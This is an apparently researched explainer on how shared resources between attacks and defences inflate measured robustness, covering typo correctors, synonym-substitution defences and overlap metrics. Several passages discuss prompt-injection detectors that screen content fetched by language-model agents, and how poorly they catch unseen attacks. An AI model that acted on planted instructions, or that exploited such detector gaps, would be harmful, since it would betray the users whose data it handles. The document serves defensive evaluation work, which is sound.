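# Knowledge leakage between attack and defence: checking whether a defence's robustness gains depend on resources it shares with the attack

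## What attack and defence can share, and why it matters

A robustness evaluation measures how often a machine learning system fails when someone is trying to make it fail. An attack is a procedure that changes or constructs inputs to cause such failures, such as misspelling words in an email until a spam filter lets it through. A defence, which some authors call a "mitigation", is any measure meant to reduce those failures, such as further training, a filter in front of the system, or a program that repairs inputs before the system receives them. To measure how much a defence helps, researchers run the attack with and without it and attribute the difference in failures to the defence.

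A defence can seem more robust than it is if its builders used the same word list, prompts or generating program as the builders of the test attack. The defence may then work on that attack and on little else. This is easy to overlook, and often the same people build both.

Every such test rests on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker and defender each know and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that a threat model usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. The problem of knowledge leakage starts with a gap in their list, which does not include what the defender knows about the attack.

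The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the system fails. A defence's robustness gain is this rate without the defence minus the rate with it, measured on the same attacks.

### A spelling corrector and its list

In this example, a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In each review, the attacker replaces one word that signals sentiment with a misspelling from list A, which pairs words with misspellings. The defender puts a spelling corrector in front of the classifier. The corrector uses list A in reverse, replacing each listed misspelling with the original word. The numbers used here are invented.

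| Where the typos come from (invented figures) | Failures in 1,000 attacked reviews, no corrector | Failures with the corrector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A, which the corrector also uses | 600 | 60 | 54 points |
| List B, from another source | 600 | 546 | 5.4 points |

Against list A, the corrector removes nine in ten failures. The remaining 60 come from misspellings that could stand for two different words, and the corrector chooses the wrong one. Only a tenth of the misspellings on list B also occur on list A, so when the testers switch to list B, the corrector has entries for about 60 of the 600 damaging typos. It repairs 54 of these and leaves the typos without an entry unchanged. The classifier and corrector are the same in both tests, and the list B attack is no more sophisticated than the list A attack.

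The test on list A is matched, meaning that attack and defence draw on the same resource. The test on list B is mismatched. Coverage is the share of the attack's items that also occur, exactly or nearly, in the defence's resources. It is 100% in the matched test and 10% in the mismatched one. The reuse effect is the average matched gain minus the average mismatched gain, here 48.6 points. In this toy case, low coverage explains the whole drop because the two lists are equally hard in every other respect, which is rarely true of real lists.

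"The corrector removes 90% of failures" is a true sentence about list A. As a sentence about typos it is badly wrong.

In a similar case from machine translation, Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected human spelling errors from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays into a look-up table, and replaced every word that had an entry with one of its recorded errors. They used the same French table, with errors for 65,156 words, to corrupt both the training text and the test text. They scored translations in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). One of their French models, trained on clean text, scored 12.58 on errors from the table and 4.27 on simulated keyboard typos. Training on the table's errors raised those scores to 27.49 and 5.30. Training on keyboard typos instead gave 13.16 on the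 table's errors and 29.75 on keyboard typos.

So the matched improvements were about 15 and 25 points, and the mismatched ones about 1 point or less. German showed much the same split, while in Czech neither kind of training helped with either kind of error. The French figures don't isolate the effect of the table, though, because keyboard typos differ from human errors in kind as well as in origin, and the experiment cannot separate those two reasons for the drop.

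### Four channels

Here, a resource is anything that an attack or defence is built from or reads, such as data, word lists, templates, generator models, labels or hidden text. Knowledge leakage occurs when a defence, during evaluation, uses a resource of the test attack that a deployed defender would not have. This can happen through four channels: shared examples, a shared generating resource, similar transformations, and hidden information that the defence reads at test time.

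Shared examples are the easiest kind of sharing to picture, because the attack's own strings appear in the defence's training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) looked for this overlap in prompt-injection detectors. These are small classifiers that check the emails, web pages and records fetched by a language-model agent for instructions planted by an outsider. One such detector is PIGuard, whose developers published its training data. Liu compared that data with BIPIA, a benchmark of planted instructions whose attack strings are split into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half, along with 31% of the benchmark's harmless emails.

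Sharing a generator with the attack can help a defence nearly as much as sharing the attack strings themselves. None of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's test half appears in PIGuard's training data. Yet when Liu restricted the test to unseen attacks, detection fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Liu attributes this to both halves coming from the same generator and being embedded in the same kinds of content. PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks from a different group. It caught 52.7% on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service records in which Liu planted attacks from another collection. The gap between these two results suggests that the change of generator may not explain the whole fall on AgentDojo. The inputs there also look different, and some benchmarks are plainly harder for this detector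 than others.

Word lists are generating resources too. Some defences for text classifiers are "certified", which means they come with a proof that replacing words with listed synonyms cannot change the classifier's answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that all but one of the certified defences they reviewed assume the defender has the attacker's synonym list. They call this unrealistic because nobody can control which synonyms an attacker uses, and their benchmark does not let any defence use the list.

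When an attack and a defence use similar transformations, they may share only a kind of edit, with no file in common. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a learned spelling corrector in front of a sentiment classifier. Their attack swaps, drops or adds letters inside a word, or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. It does not change the first or last letter of a word, or any word shorter than four letters. They trained the corrector on text damaged by the same four kinds of edit. One well-chosen edit reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the corrector raised it back to 75%.

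The edit rules also enter through the corrector's design. The corrector represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered bag of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. Consistent with this, Pruthi and colleagues report the best recovery for swaps, with 88.3% accuracy against 81.1% for dropped letters and 78.0% for added ones. Searching the training data would not reveal this overlap.

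Defences that use transformations similar to the attack's can easily end up sharing its generator, as *NeuSpell* (2020) shows. This toolkit of spelling correctors includes one that was fine-tuned with the noising strategy of Pruthi and colleagues and then tested in their experimental set-up, where it beat the earlier correctors in most cases. But in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues reduced attack success only when the attacker kept to edit rules like theirs.

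Hidden information leaks during testing, when the evaluation gives the defence something that the attacker concealed and that no deployed defender would see. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents this for guardrails, which are separate classifiers that block harmful inputs or outputs of a language model, and calls the resulting overstatement grant inflation. In the typo example, if the test script stored the clean review beside the misspelt one, one careless line of code could pass the clean review to the corrector. The corrector would then look perfect on every list, so switching lists, which exposed the problem in the table above, would not reveal this one.

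### Neighbouring faults

Two better-known faults look like leakage and call for different checks.

In ordinary test contamination, a model has seen the test items. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 72 security papers for this and other pitfalls, describes it as evaluation data overlapping with training inputs. In its experiments, including 20% of the test data in fine-tuning raised the F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by roughly 0.08 to 0.11. No attacker has to be involved. Contamination and leakage coincide when the leaked test items are themselves attacks, as they would be if someone scored PIGuard on BIPIA's training half. Otherwise, one can occur without the other. For example, someone could build the list-A corrector without seeing any test reviews. Pruthi and colleagues note that the two review collections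 they used have no review in common, which helps prevent contamination but has no bearing on whether the attack and corrector use the same edits.

In a weak-attack evaluation, testers run an existing attack with default settings, without adapting it to the defence, and report that the defence held. Carlini and colleagues consider such a result close to worthless, because earlier researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. They ask for an adaptive attacker who knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls for the same test whenever someone claims a robustness improvement. Defence papers still do not always follow this advice, and *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists non-adaptive evaluation and too-weak adversaries among their recurring problems.

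Making an attack stronger does not necessarily remove leakage, because strength usually means a harder search through the same options. An attacker who tries every misspelling on list A in every position of the review will find only the few ambiguous entries. Similarly, where a certified defence's proof holds, no attack that stays within the synonym list can succeed, however strong, but the proof does not cover synonyms outside the list. The one-letter attack of Pruthi and colleagues was already as strong as its rules allowed for a single edit, since it tried all the permitted edits until one flipped the classifier's answer.

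An attacker free to use another list would immediately expose the corrector's weakness, but only because the list had changed, and many evaluations forbid that change. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack paper must stay within the defence's declared threat model, because defeating a defence under conditions it was never claimed to handle proves little. If the declared threat model is "misspellings from list A", even a conscientious adaptive attacker will use only list A.

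A stronger attack does not solve the problem of hidden information. Zhang and colleagues use this point to distinguish their finding from the literature on weak attacks. They hold the attack, prompts, defence and judge fixed, and the measured benefit still changes with the text that the evaluator feeds to the defence. They study what an evaluation may give to the defender, whereas researchers working on adaptive attacks study what it may withhold from the attacker.

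A search for exact duplicates is worth running because it can flag shared resources for a closer look, but it can't establish whether a defence's gain depends on them. It can miss overlap that helps the defence and find overlap that doesn't. The clearest miss is PIGuard's 95.1% on attacks with no verbatim copy in its training data. Liu searched for the opening characters of each attack after standardising spacing and capitals, and describes the result as a lower bound because such a search misses paraphrases and new output from the same templates. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, another collection, though only as short prompts. When Liu planted the 62 instructions in τ-bench records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of the cases with one of the nine others. With only nine instructions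 in the second group, the gap may be noise, but there is no sign that the overlap helped.

### When sharing is fair

Sharing a resource is not a fault in itself. Large collections of real misspellings are public, including the WikEd corpus of Wikipedia corrections and the GitHub Typo Corpus, both cited in the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025). A company that runs a spam filter can get them as easily as a spammer can. If list A were such a corpus, using it in the defence would not count as knowledge leakage, because a deployed defender would have it too. An experiment that excluded it would understate what the defender can do.

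A matched test is enough to show that a corrector repairs the misspellings in a public corpus. Showing that it protects the classifier against misspellings in general takes more evidence, because an attacker can stop using the corpus whenever it stops working. Researchers who write defence papers often move from the narrow claim to the broad one without noticing, and readers make this easier. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* observes that people treat defensive claims as universal by default, while an attack only has to work once.

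The broad claim sometimes holds. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training translation models on four kinds of artificial typo made them more robust to human errors, which came from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays and were used only for testing. In Belinkov and Bisk's French experiment, by contrast, training on keyboard typos barely changed the score on human errors. Belinkov and Bisk put a typo in every word, while the later experiment left 60% of words clean, but it is hard to tell from two experiments whether this explains the disagreement. Nobody could have predicted the outcome from the training recipe alone, so a test on errors that the defence's builders had not used was necessary.

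## Listing the resources of both sides and deciding what may be shared

To look for leakage, the evaluator first lists everything that went into the attack and the defence, tracing each side's code back to its datasets, word lists, templates and generating models. The list should also include the feature extractor, which turns text or images into vectors; the judge, which decides whether an altered input is acceptable or an attack has succeeded; and the data on which the builders tuned their settings. Comparing file names is not enough, because two synonym lists with different names may come from the same word vectors.

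For every item that appears on both sides, the evaluator asks whether a deployed defender would have it. If not, its use in the defence is knowledge leakage, and the evaluator should remove it from the defence and rerun the test. If so, the defence may keep it, but a published claim of robustness beyond attacks that use that item needs a further test on attacks built from other resources.

A public resource needs two entries, one for the resource itself and one for knowing that the attacker uses it. A deployed defender can download a public synonym list but usually won't know whether the attacker has chosen the same one. A defence tested with the attacker's list therefore has an advantage that it usually wouldn't have in deployment.

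Some evaluations share resources openly and limit their claims accordingly. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, entrants had the code that generated the attacks. The two winning teams detected 97.7% of the machine-written texts, and the organisers concluded that classifiers do well against a finite set of known attacks. Some attacks were still difficult, and the lowest scores were 49.2% for replacing letters with lookalike characters, 60.6% for paraphrasing and 61.3% for replacing words with synonyms.

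### Synonym sets fixed in advance

Adversarial word substitution illustrates how the inventory works. The attacker replaces words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer, without changing the text's meaning for a human reader. Replacements for a word w come from its synonym set, S(w). *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) defines S(w) as the k words nearest to w within a fixed distance, measured between word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The attacker may keep each word or replace it with any member of its set, so a 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion.

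The contents of S(w) depend heavily on its source. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows that for the word "sets", counter-fitted vectors produce "defines", "stake" and "gambling", while the language model BERT, filling in a blank, produces "google", "a" and "from". Counter-fitting adjusts word vectors to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

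Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, try to make the attacker's choice of synonym irrelevant by giving each cluster of synonyms a single code. They go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word without a code, they find up to ten synonyms within a distance of 0.5. If any of these already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. They then give the same code to every synonym that still lacks one. They train the classifier on encoded text and encode every later input in the same way. If "film" and "movie" share a code, an attacker who swaps one for the other does not change the classifier's input.

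PWWS is an attack that greedily swaps the words that matter most to the classifier. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a normally trained recurrent network to 2.2%. Synonym encoding raised the network's accuracy under the same attack to 77.3%. It also raised the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier under attack from 40.7% to 89.3%, almost exactly its accuracy on unaltered reviews.

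However, Wang and colleagues built the synonym set from counter-fitted GloVe vectors "for all methods", which appears to include the attacks. They did this to make the comparison fair. It is fair between one defence and another, but it also gives every defence the attacker's source. The inventory for their test looks like this:

| Resource | In the attack | In the defence | Would a deployed defender have it? |
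|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Counter-fitted GloVe | Counter-fitted GloVe | Yes, they are public |
| Choice of synonym source | The testers' choice | The same choice | No, a real attacker can pick another source |
| Attack programs | PWWS and two others | The same three, for tuning the distance and the number of synonyms | Yes, but without knowing which one the attacker will run |
| Texts | Test texts from IMDB, AG News and Yahoo! Answers | Training texts from the same collections | Probably, if it trains on the kind of text it receives |
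| Grammar judge | A language model, in one attack | None | Not shared |

The second row is more serious because Wang and colleagues claim a defence against synonym substitution in general. The third row looks less worrying. They chose the distance and the number of synonyms by watching accuracy under the three attacks on IMDB, but the defence also worked well on AG News, a collection of news articles, where it raised the recurrent network's accuracy under PWWS from 30.0% to 86.5%. Peculiarities of the IMDB film reviews therefore can't explain much of the gain, although the attacks were the same throughout.

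Access to an attack program can also help a defence very little. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on extra examples generated by PWWS. On IMDB, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 4.4% to only 5.3%. They suspect the method needed far more examples than PWWS, a slow attack, could generate.

In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) replace words with random synonyms in both training and testing. Each time a text comes up, they draw a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum and choose words to match it. Training texts keep their original labels. At test time, the substitution may remove the attacker's carefully chosen word before the classifier receives the text. With this defence, a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack rose from 13.5% to 81.2%.

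If the attacker's word is missing from the defence's synonym source, random substitution leaves it in place. Random changes to the surrounding words could still disrupt the attack, so this defence may depend less on a shared list than synonym encoding does. Confirming this would require a test in which the attack and defence use separate lists.

### What SAFER proves

Unlike these two defences, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) comes with a proof. It uses two sets for each word w. S(w) contains the substitutes available to the attacker, and P(w), the perturbation set, contains the words the defence uses for random substitution. P(w) is made up of the 100 words closest to w among those reachable through chains of synonyms, or all of them if there are fewer than 100.

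SAFER makes many copies of an incoming text, replacing each word at random with a member of its perturbation set. The classifier labels every copy, and SAFER returns the most common label. g(X, c) is the share of copies of text X that receive label c.

The proof depends on how little the attacker can change this vote. When the attacker replaces w with w′, the random copies draw on P(w′) instead of P(w). If the two sets are identical, the expected vote doesn't change at all. In general, SAFER takes the worst case over the attacker's options:

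q(w) = the smallest value of |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)| over all w′ in S(w)

Ye and colleagues prove that, if the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than Q, where Q is 1 minus the product of these overlaps. In the worst case, the correct label loses Q and its closest rival gains Q, so the prediction is safe when the correct label leads by more than 2Q.

Suppose only two words in a sentence have synonyms, with made-up overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95. The product is 0.855, so Q is 0.145, and the correct label needs a lead of more than 0.29. A vote of 80% to 15% is certified because the lead is 0.65. A vote of 60% to 40% has a lead of only 0.20, so it is not certified, even if no substitution would change the answer. SAFER estimates the votes from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small, chosen probability of error.

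The guarantee covers every combination of substitutions inside S(w), including ones that no known attack would find. It does not extend to words outside S(w), because the calculation of q(w) includes only words in S(w). Adding more words to S(w) can make certification impossible. If one new substitute has a perturbation set with no word in common with P(w), then q(w) is 0 and Q is 1. No label can lead by more than 2, so SAFER could not certify any text containing w. Ye and colleagues leave the "out-of-list attack", which uses words outside S(w), to future work.

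With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews tested. Ye and colleagues compare this with the 20.1% accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier under the TextFooler attack, and infer that SAFER's accuracy under the same attack must be at least 87.35%. That follows only if every word TextFooler substitutes for a word w belongs to S(w), SAFER's synonym set for w.

### A benchmark that withholds the list

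Li and colleagues tested SAFER in 2021 without giving it the attacker's synonym set, and its accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 39.5%. This does not contradict the proof, because the attacker and defender used different lists and the test also changed how SAFER combines its votes. But it does show that little can be inferred from the certified figure about accuracy in a test with other words.

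The benchmark uses BERT classifiers, the AG News and IMDB collections, and three attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. It allows at most 50 substitutes per word and limits the share of words an attack may change to 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB. A separate model checks whether the altered text is still similar enough to the original. The benchmark also marks which defences need a predefined synonym set. These include SAFER, DNE and ASCC. DNE and ASCC train the classifier on the region of vector space between a word and its synonyms.

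FreeLB does not need a synonym set. During training, it shifts the word vectors in the direction that most increases the model's loss, within a small limit. FreeLB++, a variant by Li and colleagues, removes the limit. RanMASK, a certified defence, does not need a synonym set either.

| Defence | Needs a synonym set | Accuracy under TextFooler, AG News | Accuracy under TextFooler, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
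| None | – | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| SAFER | Yes | 31.8% | 39.5% |
| DNE | Yes | 28.7% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | Yes | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| FreeLB | No | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| RanMASK | No | 37.9% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | No | 51.5% | 45.3% |

These results don't isolate the effect of sharing, because the defences differ in much more than their use of a list. The ranking also depends on the dataset, with SAFER behind RanMASK on AG News but far ahead of it on IMDB. Changing only the voting rule also has a large effect. On AG News under TextFooler, SAFER scored 31.8% when it averaged the classifier's scores, as in the main comparison, and 78.6% when it counted votes. Li and colleagues attribute the higher figure to vote counts giving the attack too little information to guide its search.

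A smaller experiment in the same paper comes much closer. Li and colleagues ran SAFER, DNE and ASCC on AG News twice, once with the attacker's synonym set and once with a different set. Without any defence, TextFooler succeeded on 79.6% of texts. Subtracting its success rate against each defence gives these gains:

| Defence | Gain with the attacker's set | Gain with a different set |
|---|---|---|
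| SAFER | 29.3 points | 13.5 points |
| DNE | 25.6 points | 9.8 points |
| ASCC | 22.3 points | 10.0 points |

All three defences lost more than half of their gain, which is the best evidence here that a shared list can inflate a result. The exact size of the loss is less certain for two reasons, one of which could make it an overestimate and the other an underestimate.

The two synonym sets also differ in quality. The attacker's set comes from counter-fitted vectors, while the defender's replacement comes from plain GloVe vectors, which are not corrected to keep antonyms apart. Some of the loss in robustness may therefore come from training on worse synonyms rather than from no longer sharing the attacker's set. A second attack built from the plain vectors would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment does not include one.

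The replacement set still overlaps with the attacker's. Li and colleagues report that 69.7% of the words in the defender's set appear in the attacker's vocabulary, and that for those words the attacker's set contains 73% of the defender's synonyms. Less overlap might have reduced the defences' robustness gains further.

Withholding the synonym set does not stop a defence from sharing other listed resources with the attack. Adversarial data augmentation, which trains a classifier on the output of a chosen attack, scored 38.6% under TextFooler on AG News, second only to FreeLB++. Li and colleagues point out that this method requires knowing the attack in advance. FreeLB++ may also depend on knowledge of the attacks, though to a lesser degree. Its accuracy under the benchmark's own attacks peaked at 30 search steps, the number they used for it on AG News.

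Later work has not resolved the issue. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, call access to the attacker's synonym set "often unrealistic in practice", yet their own certificate also covers a fixed synonym set S(w) of eight neighbours within a set distance. They tested several defences against attacks that take synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, counter-fitted vectors or the word database HowNet. Synonym encoding on a convolutional network scored 62.2%, 63.5% and 61.5% on IMDB, so changing the source made little difference.

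That would be good news for list-based defences if each attack could use its whole source. Bouri and colleagues don't make clear whether the attacks were restricted to the fixed sets, which would make similar scores unsurprising. They also describe 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers as "certified robust accuracy", but in their results this is the accuracy under the HowNet attack, which doesn't prove robustness to all substitutions in S(w).

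### Does a proof need a list?

Defenders can reasonably answer the complaint about predefined sets by arguing that a known synonym set is part of the threat model. If an attacker may replace any word with any other, "a wonderful film" can become "a dreadful film", and the classifier ought to change its answer. A proof of robustness therefore has to be based on a defined set of allowed changes. Fixing S(w) defines them, just as a proof for an image classifier might fix how much each pixel can change.

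This argument is right as a defence of the mathematics, and it also justifies comparing certified methods on a common set. Ye and colleagues, for example, certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews with a convolutional network, against 79.74% for an earlier method. Knowledge of S(w) gives neither method an unfair advantage, and the result is informative as long as the set is reported with it.

The reply fails when the robustness claim doesn't mention the synonym set. Ye and colleagues define S(w) carefully, but they claim in their conclusion that "all the possible perturbations cannot break down the system". They built their list from one set of vectors at one similarity threshold, so an attacker with a different thesaurus could use legitimate synonyms that the list omits.

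Not every proof needs this kind of assumption. RanMASK provides a certificate without a synonym list, though it must still place some limit on the attacker, who could otherwise rewrite the whole text. On AG News, its accuracy on unaltered articles was 91.7%, compared with 94.5% for plain BERT. That is a modest loss for dropping an assumption that a defender cannot enforce, but RanMASK's weak result on IMDB suggests that the loss in robustness can be larger.

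### When the overlap helps the attacker

An attacker can also benefit from resources that would be unavailable in practice. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the target model, so a common approach is to train a substitute, called a surrogate, find altered inputs that fool it, and try them on the target. This works best when the two models have learned similar boundaries between classes, which is likely if they were trained on the same data.

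In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by how much the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete, and complete overlap includes different samples from the same distribution. Among attacks that cannot query the target, researchers have studied complete overlap most. Suya and colleagues consider it more realistic that an attacker has plenty of roughly similar images from the internet but no access to the target's distribution. They found no attacks designed for that situation.

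A list of the attacker's data may not show the overlap. An attacker who downloads a pretrained surrogate collects no images, but still benefits if its developers trained it on the target's dataset. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attacks by the surrogate's training data. The inventory should do the same, and should record whether a real attacker would have each item on the attacker's side.

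Ignoring a difference in resources can make an attack look better than it is. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogates and had compared well with Square Attack, which uses none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries to the target on average, and Square Attack needed 2,317. When they started Square Attack from images that fooled the same four surrogates, it needed 117 queries and succeeded every time, against 97.7% for ODS-RGF. The earlier advantage of ODS-RGF had come from its surrogates.

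A defence that withstands a privileged attacker should also withstand an ordinary one, so testing with a privileged attacker is unlikely to understate the defended model's failure rate. But it can overstate the gain from adding the defence. Suppose an ordinary attack fools the undefended model 30% of the time and the defended model 10% of the time. With the target's training data, the same attack might fool them 90% and 40% of the time. The defended model now fails more often, but the gain has grown from 20 percentage points to 50.

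This could have happened in one of the tests in the synonym-encoding paper. Wang and colleagues used PWWS to alter news articles until they fooled an undefended convolutional network, the surrogate, then gave the same articles to recurrent networks. Accuracy was 70.0% for an undefended recurrent network and 90.5% for one with synonym encoding. All of these models were trained on the same data, AG News. The surrogate also had no encoder, which made it more like the undefended target than the defended one. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore come from the choice of surrogate. Repeating the test with surrogates trained on other news articles, with and without an encoder, would measure how much.

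## Measuring overlap in word lists, prompts and attack families

An inventory can show that an attack and a defence use the same resource, but the shared part may supply most of the attack or almost none of it. An evaluator has to count the shared items to find out, and the result depends on the denominator and on what counts as a match.

### Coverage and Jaccard similarity

Call the set of items in the attack A and the set of items in the defence D. A ∩ D contains the items in both sets, A ∪ D contains the items in at least one of them, and vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. In this notation, coverage is:

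coverage = |A ∩ D| / |A|

Researchers who look for duplicates often use Jaccard similarity instead, which divides by all the distinct items on either side:

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ D| / |A ∪ D|

The two can disagree badly. These invented figures are for an attack that uses 100 misspellings.

| Length of the defence's list | Attack misspellings on it | Coverage | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
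| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 11.1% |

The 1,000-word list covers every misspelling the attacker can use. The list in the last row covers only a fifth of them but has the higher Jaccard value because it is short.

If coverage is c and the defence's list is r times as long as the attack's, Jaccard similarity equals c / (1 + r − c). At full coverage this is 1/r. A rule that flags pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 therefore misses every defence list more than twice as long as the attack's, even one that contains the attack's entire list.

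The same is true of real lists. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* gives candidate replacements for four words in the news headline "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". For "On", counter-fitted vectors produce 30 candidates, and BERT also produces 30 when it reconstructs the sentence with "On" left in place. Suppose the attacker uses the vectors and the defender uses BERT. The lists share seven words: "around", "about", "in", "to", "at", "for" and "onto". Coverage is therefore 7/30, or 23.3%. Together the lists contain 53 distinct words, so Jaccard similarity is 7/53, or 13.2%.

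If "On" is replaced with a blank, BERT gives a different list of 30 candidates. Merging the two BERT lists gives the defender 51 words, but still only seven in common with the attacker's list. Coverage stays at 23.3%, while Jaccard similarity falls to 9.5% even though nothing has changed for the attacker.

Coverage of a candidate list can also mislead, because an attacker doesn't use every candidate. TextFooler, which takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, turned the start of this headline into "The Race is Around: Second Privy Remit Set". For the four replaced words, BERT's reconstruction lists contain only 15 of the vectors' 120 candidates (12.5%), but they contain two of the four replacements TextFooler chose, "around" and "set". Four words are far too few to estimate how large this difference usually is, but they show why an evaluator should compute coverage twice, once over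 everything the attack could use and once over the replacements in its successful attacks.

### What counts as a match

Even exact matching needs a rule for which differences to ignore. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* prints the vectors' candidates with a capital letter and BERT's without one, so a program that compared the strings as printed would find no common words. Auditors usually normalise case and spacing first, and they can also ignore inflections. For "Sets", the two lists have three words in common after lower-casing. Counting "determine" and "determining" as matches for "determines" raises the total to five and coverage from 10% to 16.7%.

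How loose the match should be depends on how the defence uses its resource. A look-up table with an entry for "definately" does not correct "definatly", so counting near matches as overlap would overstate what the table covers. A trained classifier can generalise from one attack to similar ones, so searching its training data only for exact matches will understate what it has learned.

A common check for overlap between whole prompts looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A shared run of 13 words is unlikely to be a coincidence unless both texts contain the same standard phrase. But a prompt shorter than 13 words has no 13-grams, so the check misses even an exact copy of a 12-word attack. Changing one word can also remove every match. In a 25-word prompt, for example, every 13-gram includes the thirteenth word, so replacing that word is enough. Long n-grams are therefore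 a poor check for word-substitution attacks, which change words by design.

Searching for shorter runs of words misses less overlap. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a family of openly released language models, used 8-grams to remove benchmark questions from the models' training prompts. The search found mathematics problems that differed from benchmark questions only in the numbers. *Tulu 3* also tried embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. Embeddings can in principle find paraphrases, but it was difficult to distinguish a paraphrase from a text that merely came from a similar distribution.

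An embedding check compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each attack prompt, the evaluator finds the most similar item in the defence's data. Coverage, with this looser definition of a match, is the share of attack prompts whose similarity to that item is above a threshold.

There is no agreed similarity threshold for overlap. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2025), which concerns a tool for deciding when a language model should call outside software, describes 0.7 as the usual threshold for near-duplicates and reports a highest similarity of 0.6867 between its test and training queries. Other auditors treat 0.70 as a sign of a shared topic and look for paraphrases at 0.85. The same score may not mean the same closeness across these audits, because they use different embedding models. A larger defence dataset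 also tends to produce closer matches because it contains more candidates.

Jaccard similarity is more useful for comparing two single prompts of similar length, each treated as a set of words or short runs of words. It understates the overlap when one text contains the other. If an attack of 20 different words appears in full within an email of 200 different words, the Jaccard value is 10%, while coverage, the share of the attack's words found in the email, is 100%.

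Attackers who use the same template can produce texts that none of these checks links. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Two of its sources have no file in common, even after normalisation. Grouping the files by structure, however, produced 26 groups that contained files from both sources. These groups accounted for 42.35% of one source and 62.99% of the other. Training a detector on either source would therefore expose it to the structure of much of the other, but to none of its files. *MaliciousSkillBench* cautions that a common structure does not establish copying or a common attacker.

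### The ESLD audit

Collections of attack prompts often reuse material from a few earlier collections, so a test on a "new" collection may consist partly of old attacks. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, tried to prevent this overlap when assembling data for a prompt-injection detector. ESLD runs a text partway through an existing guardrail and classifies the internal vector computed by that point, without waiting for a written verdict. Narendra wanted to test the detector on sources left out of its training, which is informative only if those sources differ from the training sources.

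Narendra started with more than 30 public datasets and compared each candidate source with a pool of all the other sources of the same class (attack or harmless). He first measured the share of prompts that had at least one 13-gram in common with the pool. He then used MPNet, an embedding model, to find each prompt's nearest neighbour in the pool. Neighbours at a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more counted as strong paraphrases, and those at 0.70 or more as looser overlap in topic.

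A source passed if at most 5% of its prompts shared a 13-gram with the pool and at most 5% had a neighbour at 0.85. The results also include figures for 0.70, but the rule doesn't use them. Fourteen sources passed. Among them, the highest 13-gram rate was 0.07%, and the highest rate at 0.85 was 0.87%, for dolly15k, a set of harmless instructions. Even at 0.70, dolly15k's rate was only 3.33%.

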